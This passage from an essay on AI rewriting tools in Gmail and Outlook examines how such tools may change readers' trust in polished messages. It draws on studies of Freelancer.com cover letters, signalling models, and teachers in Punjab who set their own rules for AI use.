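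Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* puts the number of Gmail users at 3 billion and announces free access to "Help me write", which drafts an email from a prompt or refines one the user has typed. In November 2026, Google (2026) began extending the tool to all adults with work or school accounts. It is on by default, but users and their organisations can turn it off. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* limits free access for personal accounts to the United States, but the November announcement lists personal accounts without that limit.

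"On by default" means that the button is there, but Gmail doesn't rewrite an email until the user asks. Google's instructions list three options, Formalize, Friendly and Shorten, so Ruth could get her friendly note with a tap or two. According to Android Authority's *Google opens its smartest Gmail writing feature to basically everyone* (2026), the version for many paying customers also adapts to the user's style by drawing on emails they have sent. Android Authority had earlier described a shortcut in Gmail's phone app that offers to refine a draft once it reaches 12 words, and Ruth's blunt draft has 13.

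In Outlook, Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, can comment on a draft's tone, clarity and likely effect on the reader. The "Apply all suggestions" button then rewrites the whole email. Another tool lets people rewrite text with Copilot as they compose. According to itelio's *(Updated) Collaborate with Copilot in Outlook while drafting email*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, this tool is on by default for people with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. A later notice, itelio's *Microsoft Outlook*, dates the worldwide release to July and August 2026.

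Google's instructions for AI rewriting don't mention a label telling recipients that a message was rewritten, and Microsoft's coaching instructions go straight from approving the new text to sending it. European law now requires a machine-readable mark in substantially rewritten text, but the recipient would still see an ordinary email.

### How many people use it

Independent figures on use are scarce and already old. Zhu and Molnar's figure of 45.7% dates from November 2024 and includes people who had used a chatbot for only one message in two weeks. Only 13.6% of participants had used one for messages on at least half of the days, and 1.2% had done so every day. Both companies have since made the help much easier to reach, so the figures are probably higher now.

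A built-in tool can spread quickly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for any advertised job. Of the workers who could use it, 64.6% tried it at least once, and it produced 16.8% of all letters sent in the following five months. Most people sent these letters with little or no editing. Cui and colleagues think that GPT-4 wrote letters of similar quality, but it cost $20 a month and workers had to copy in each job description.

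If AI rewriting is built into messaging, readers could give less weight to all polished writing, or treat AI help as they treat spellcheck. They could also go on accepting it in some messages and resenting it in others.

### If readers come to expect AI

The formula used earlier to estimate how likely readers think AI use is can also give a rough idea of what would happen if they thought it more likely. A reader who isn't sure about a message forms the impression

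*U* = *H* − *p* × (*H* − *A*)

where *p* is the probability the reader gives to AI, *H* (0.39 for Alex's emails) is the impression of a sender known to have written alone, and *A* (−0.94) is that of one known to have used a chatbot for everything. The AI penalty, *H* − *A*, is 1.33.

Readers who knew only that Alex might have used a chatbot judged Alex as if there were a 19.4% chance (*p*) that the message was AI-written. If they came to think that half of such messages were AI-written, their impression of Alex would fall to 0.39 − 0.5 × 1.33, or about −0.28. At 80%, it would fall to −0.67. The table also shows what happens if the 1.33 penalty shrinks.

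| Reader's estimate of AI use | Penalty stays at 1.33 | Penalty halves | Penalty falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 80% | −0.67 | −0.14 | 0.12 |

Readers' impression of Alex depends on the product of *p* and the penalty, and that product is now about 0.26. If *p* rises to 80% while the penalty falls to a quarter of its present size, the product is about 0.27, and readers think about as well of Alex as they do today. If *p* rises to 50%, the penalty would have to fall by about 60% to leave their impression unchanged.

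As AI help becomes common, readers could easily come to suspect it more often and mind it less. The evidence that they would mind it less is thin. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, frequent AI users penalised senders only slightly less than others did, which would not offset a large rise in suspicion.

The calculation also assumes that *H* stays the same, although a message known to be the sender's own work might earn more credit if such messages became rare. The calculation doesn't apply to readers who never think about AI. Readers who learned nothing about how Alex's email was written behaved as if *p* were close to zero, so the most important change for them would be starting to consider that AI might have been used.

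Readers may take a long time to adjust to built-in rewriting. Zhu and Molnar cite a 2018 experiment with software that warns people about fraudulent emails. People learned how much to trust the warnings by using the software and finding out whether it had been right, but not by only reading a description of its reliability. Owen might read a dozen articles about AI in email without changing how he reads Ruth's messages. He rarely finds out whether she wrote a particular message herself, so he gets almost no feedback.

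### When polish is free

If readers began to consider whether AI had rewritten a message, they would have good reason to give less weight to its polish. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses "mental proof" to mean an observable act that gives others good grounds to believe something about a person's mind, such as that they care or understand. People need such proof most when they have a motive to lie and no reputation to rely on.

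A sincere apology has to show that the writer understands what went wrong and values the relationship enough to have thought it through. It fails if it misunderstands the offence, however much effort it took, or if it is accurate but looks effortless. If Owen apologises to Ruth for the late figures and mentions that she had to stand in front of her manager with an incomplete report, he shows that he has considered what his delay did to her. A chatbot working from "apologise for the late figures" could not have supplied that detail.

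Software is also starting to supply such details. According to Google's instructions, "Help me write" can take details from the user's other emails and files without being asked. If Ruth had mentioned the meeting in an earlier message, the tool might mention it in Owen's apology, and a specific detail would then be weaker evidence that Owen had thought about her.

Tact stops distinguishing considerate people from others once it takes everyone almost no effort, but a rewriting tool may not reduce the effort that much. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that if a tool only halves the effort for everyone, some difference between people remains.

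Suppose that a reputation for consideration is worth 12 units of effort to anyone in Ruth's office, and that each tactful sentence takes a considerate person 1 unit and an inconsiderate person 4. Three tactful sentences are then enough to set a considerate person apart, because they take her 3 units of effort but would take an inconsiderate person 12, leaving that person with no net gain.

Now suppose that a writing tool lowers the effort per sentence to 0.5 for the considerate person and 1 for the inconsiderate one. The considerate person now needs 12 sentences to stand out, for a total effort of 6, twice as much as before. If the tool had halved the effort per sentence for both people, the considerate person would need six sentences and the total effort would still be 3.

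Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches a similar result in a formal model of people who use written work, such as job applications, to show their ability. When AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, the stronger applicants must produce more to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh the effort AI saves them. They may instead stop trying to stand out, so that everyone sends much the same application and readers learn nothing about ability from it. Or they can turn to evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised trial task.

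Vaccari's model concerns ability, but a conversation between colleagues is something like a supervised trial. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that in conversation the other person can ask questions the speaker could not prepare for. Owen could ask Ruth in the corridor what she had heard about his workload, and he would learn more from her answer than from the line in her note. People might check an apology this way, but few would bother to check a reminder about sales figures.

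### What happened to cover letters

Employers on Freelancer.com have already been through a similar change. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the site, where workers send a short letter and name a price. It used a language model to measure how closely each letter fitted the job. Before chatbots were common, improving the fit by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value fit, because workers whose letters fitted better had put in more effort and were more likely to complete the job.

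After chatbots spread, employers became much less willing to pay extra for workers whose cover letters fit the job well. How well a letter fit also stopped predicting whether the worker would finish the job. Among letters written with the hiring site's own AI tool, the better-fitting ones had taken less effort on average.

Cui and colleagues measured fit more simply, by shared keywords, in millions of letters from applicants for web programming and internet marketing jobs. After the site introduced its tool, the correlation between a letter's fit and the chance that the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. The drop was larger among employers who had hired in the same field shortly before, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like. Employers relied more on the site's score for past work, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22%.

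The fall also affected letters written without the site's tool. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they could not reward applicants who hadn't. Some of those applicants had probably used ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so the finding doesn't isolate letters that people wrote without AI. It still suggests that a sender can lose credit because of what other senders do.

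Galdin and Silbert estimated what would happen to hiring if letters carried no information. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because more able workers tend to charge more and, without a convincing letter, have to compete on price. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before chatbots, not from an observed change in hiring. Cui and colleagues studied actual hiring and found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the first five months.

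This is the best evidence that readers can learn to discount polished writing, but employers on the site were in a good position to learn. The average job in Cui and colleagues' data attracted about 50 applications, so an employer could see them becoming more alike. Employers also found out whether the person they hired did the work. Owen reads one reminder at a time and never learns whether a friendly sentence was sincere. If he learns to discount polish, he will probably do so more slowly, and perhaps at work before he does with friends.

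### As unremarkable as spellcheck

Readers don't think less of people for using a spellchecker, and they could come to see AI rewriting the same way. Readers' trust in JT hardly fell when JT used AI only to refine a work email. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that people forgive light corrections to an apology because the corrections don't make it seem that less thought went into it.

AI rewriting could become unremarkable without earning writers any credit. Correct spelling impresses nobody now, but a mistake can still make its writer look careless. In the formula, the penalty disappears when *H* and *A* become equal, which could happen anywhere between 0.39 and −0.94. Readers might come to think as well of Alex with a chatbot as without one. Or they might stop being moved by an eloquent thank-you email, whoever wrote it, and the penalty would disappear because human writers had lost the credit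 they used to get.

The replicant effect offers some support for the idea that norms could change painlessly. Airbnb guests distrusted AI-like profiles only when they expected a mixture of AI-written and human-written ones, which suggests that trust is lowest when some people use the tools and others don't. A default button keeps the mixture going, because each user decides whether to press it. If an email service rewrote all outgoing messages, Ruth would have no choice about using the tool, and Owen could conclude nothing about her from her use of it.

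Comparing AI rewriting to spellcheck is also comforting because spellcheck changes so little. It wouldn't have made Ruth's message say that she knew how busy Owen had been. People may accept help with wording long before they accept claims and feelings that the sender didn't supply.

### Teachers working out their own rules

Lasting rules could differ by type of message. Readers already judge AI help with love letters more harshly than help with computer code. Teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, have been deciding where to draw such lines without official guidance. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 of them between March and October 2026, and with four administrators and one student.

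The table shows how much help the teachers accepted with some of their tasks.

| Task | AI draft or more | Ideas or checking only | No AI | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plans | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Feedback on students' work | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Report-card comments | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Messages to parents | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

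The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to whether a teacher can check the result. A teacher can compare a lesson plan with the textbook and a marked quiz with its answer key, but there is no written standard for comforting a student who has been ill, so the teacher has to rely on knowing the student. One of the two teachers who accepted help with encouragement first told the software about the student's circumstances.

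Some teachers rejected AI drafts even when they could check them. Only one of the six government-school teachers accepted an AI draft or a larger role for AI in marking quizzes, compared with four of the five private-school teachers. The government-school teachers who refused had answer keys too, but they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. They saw marking as a message to the student as well as a calculation, and thought AI would spoil the message.

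The teachers disagreed about whether to disclose AI use. One would always tell students, who recognised AI text anyway. Another expected students to dismiss feedback once they knew AI was involved, but would disclose AI use in marking based on a rubric because the method could be explained. A third accepted disclosure for assessment but resisted it for welcome notes and personal remarks. The one student interviewed accepted AI wording if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in without reading it.

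The researchers conclude that people hear a disclosure as a report on whether the teacher reviewed the work. They suggest saying what the teacher checked and changed instead of attaching a bare label. Ruth could write something like "I had this reworded, and I've checked the dates". The suggestion is untested, and one student is very little evidence of how recipients would react.

The study relies on 13 teachers' accounts of their own habits, so it can't show how common any rule is, but it does show that rules vary between workplaces. One vice-principal banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an answer contradicted the textbook, but teachers kept using it informally and administrators used it too. At another institute, the principal said there was no policy and everyone used AI as they liked. One private-school teacher received a monthly award for using AI in lesson plans, while another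 had met colleagues who thought only an ignorant teacher would rely on ChatGPT. An email written with AI could therefore be normal in one staff room and embarrassing in another.

### Who gains and who loses

Fluent writers lose some, but not all, of their advantage. On Freelancer.com, workers who had written the best-tailored cover letters before an AI writing tool was introduced improved least by using it. Careful editing of the AI's draft still seemed to help. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer than usual editing a draft, the chance of a job offer was about 0.3 percentage points higher, which is two thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters (under half a percent). Workers may have edited longer when a job suited them, so the editing might not explain the whole gain.

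People writing in a second language should gain most at first, since software can remove mistakes that readers wrongly take for carelessness or lack of ability. In the Princeton trust games, AI help raised payoffs when the original messages were in poor English. But if readers begin to give less credit for polished writing, these writers will lose some of that benefit. People who spent years learning to write excellent English will lose more, because readers will no longer be able to tell their skill from the software's.

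The use of AI for messages also varies with income and education. In November 2024, people with household incomes above $100,000 had used chatbots for messages on an average of 2.78 of the past 14 days, compared with 1.87 days for those below $50,000. People with professional or doctoral degrees had done so on about twice as many days as people without a college degree. The gaps in general chatbot use were small. Free tools inside email could narrow the gap in messaging, but Outlook's rewriting still needs a paid licence and many of Gmail's better features need a subscription.

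People who choose not to use the tools could lose out under either of the broader changes. If readers discount all polished writing, these people will get less credit for writing carefully, as the cover letters suggest. If polish becomes as ordinary as correct spelling, plain messages will start to look rude. Ruth's "Send them today" might have passed as brisk in an office of brisk emails, but it would look much colder among dozens of notes that software had made friendly. These people would do better if norms split by kind of message, because they would still get credit for writing a condolence letter unaided, provided the reader believed they had.

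Newcomers may lose the most. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a student in a country without a trusted system of qualifications. Such a student could once persuade a busy professor to help by writing a thoughtful email, which showed ability and motivation. If a short prompt can produce the same email, the professor has less reason to answer, while a student from a famous university still has other ways to be believed. The shift on Freelancer.com towards scores for past work also favours people who already have a record. In an office, a new colleague will find it harder than Ruth to make a good impression on Owen by email, because Owen has known Ruth for years.

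### When software reads the message first

Recipients are getting AI tools too. Gmail summarises long conversations at the top of the thread, and Outlook offers similar summaries. Google's AI Inbox picks out tasks and important senders. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reports that Google began offering AI Inbox in October to English-speaking users in the United States with work accounts, along with a voice assistant that finds details across their emails.

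Tools that summarize messages help people with more email than they can read, but they pick out information and tasks. An employee who spends time on a careful, kind message may find that the recipient saw only one line of it. Nobody in the experiments described so far read a summary in place of a message, so these experiments offer little evidence of how people would judge a sender from a summary alone. Someone who reads only the summary might form no view of the sender's warmth, or might blame the sender for a coldness that came from the software.

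Ruth's note could go through both kinds of tool. Hers would add a greeting, a sentence of sympathy and thanks. Owen's might reduce all of it to "Send Ruth the figures today", which is close to the last sentence of her blunt draft. His tool would then have undone most of the change in tone but not the change in meaning, because Ruth's tool had already removed her complaint that the figures were late.
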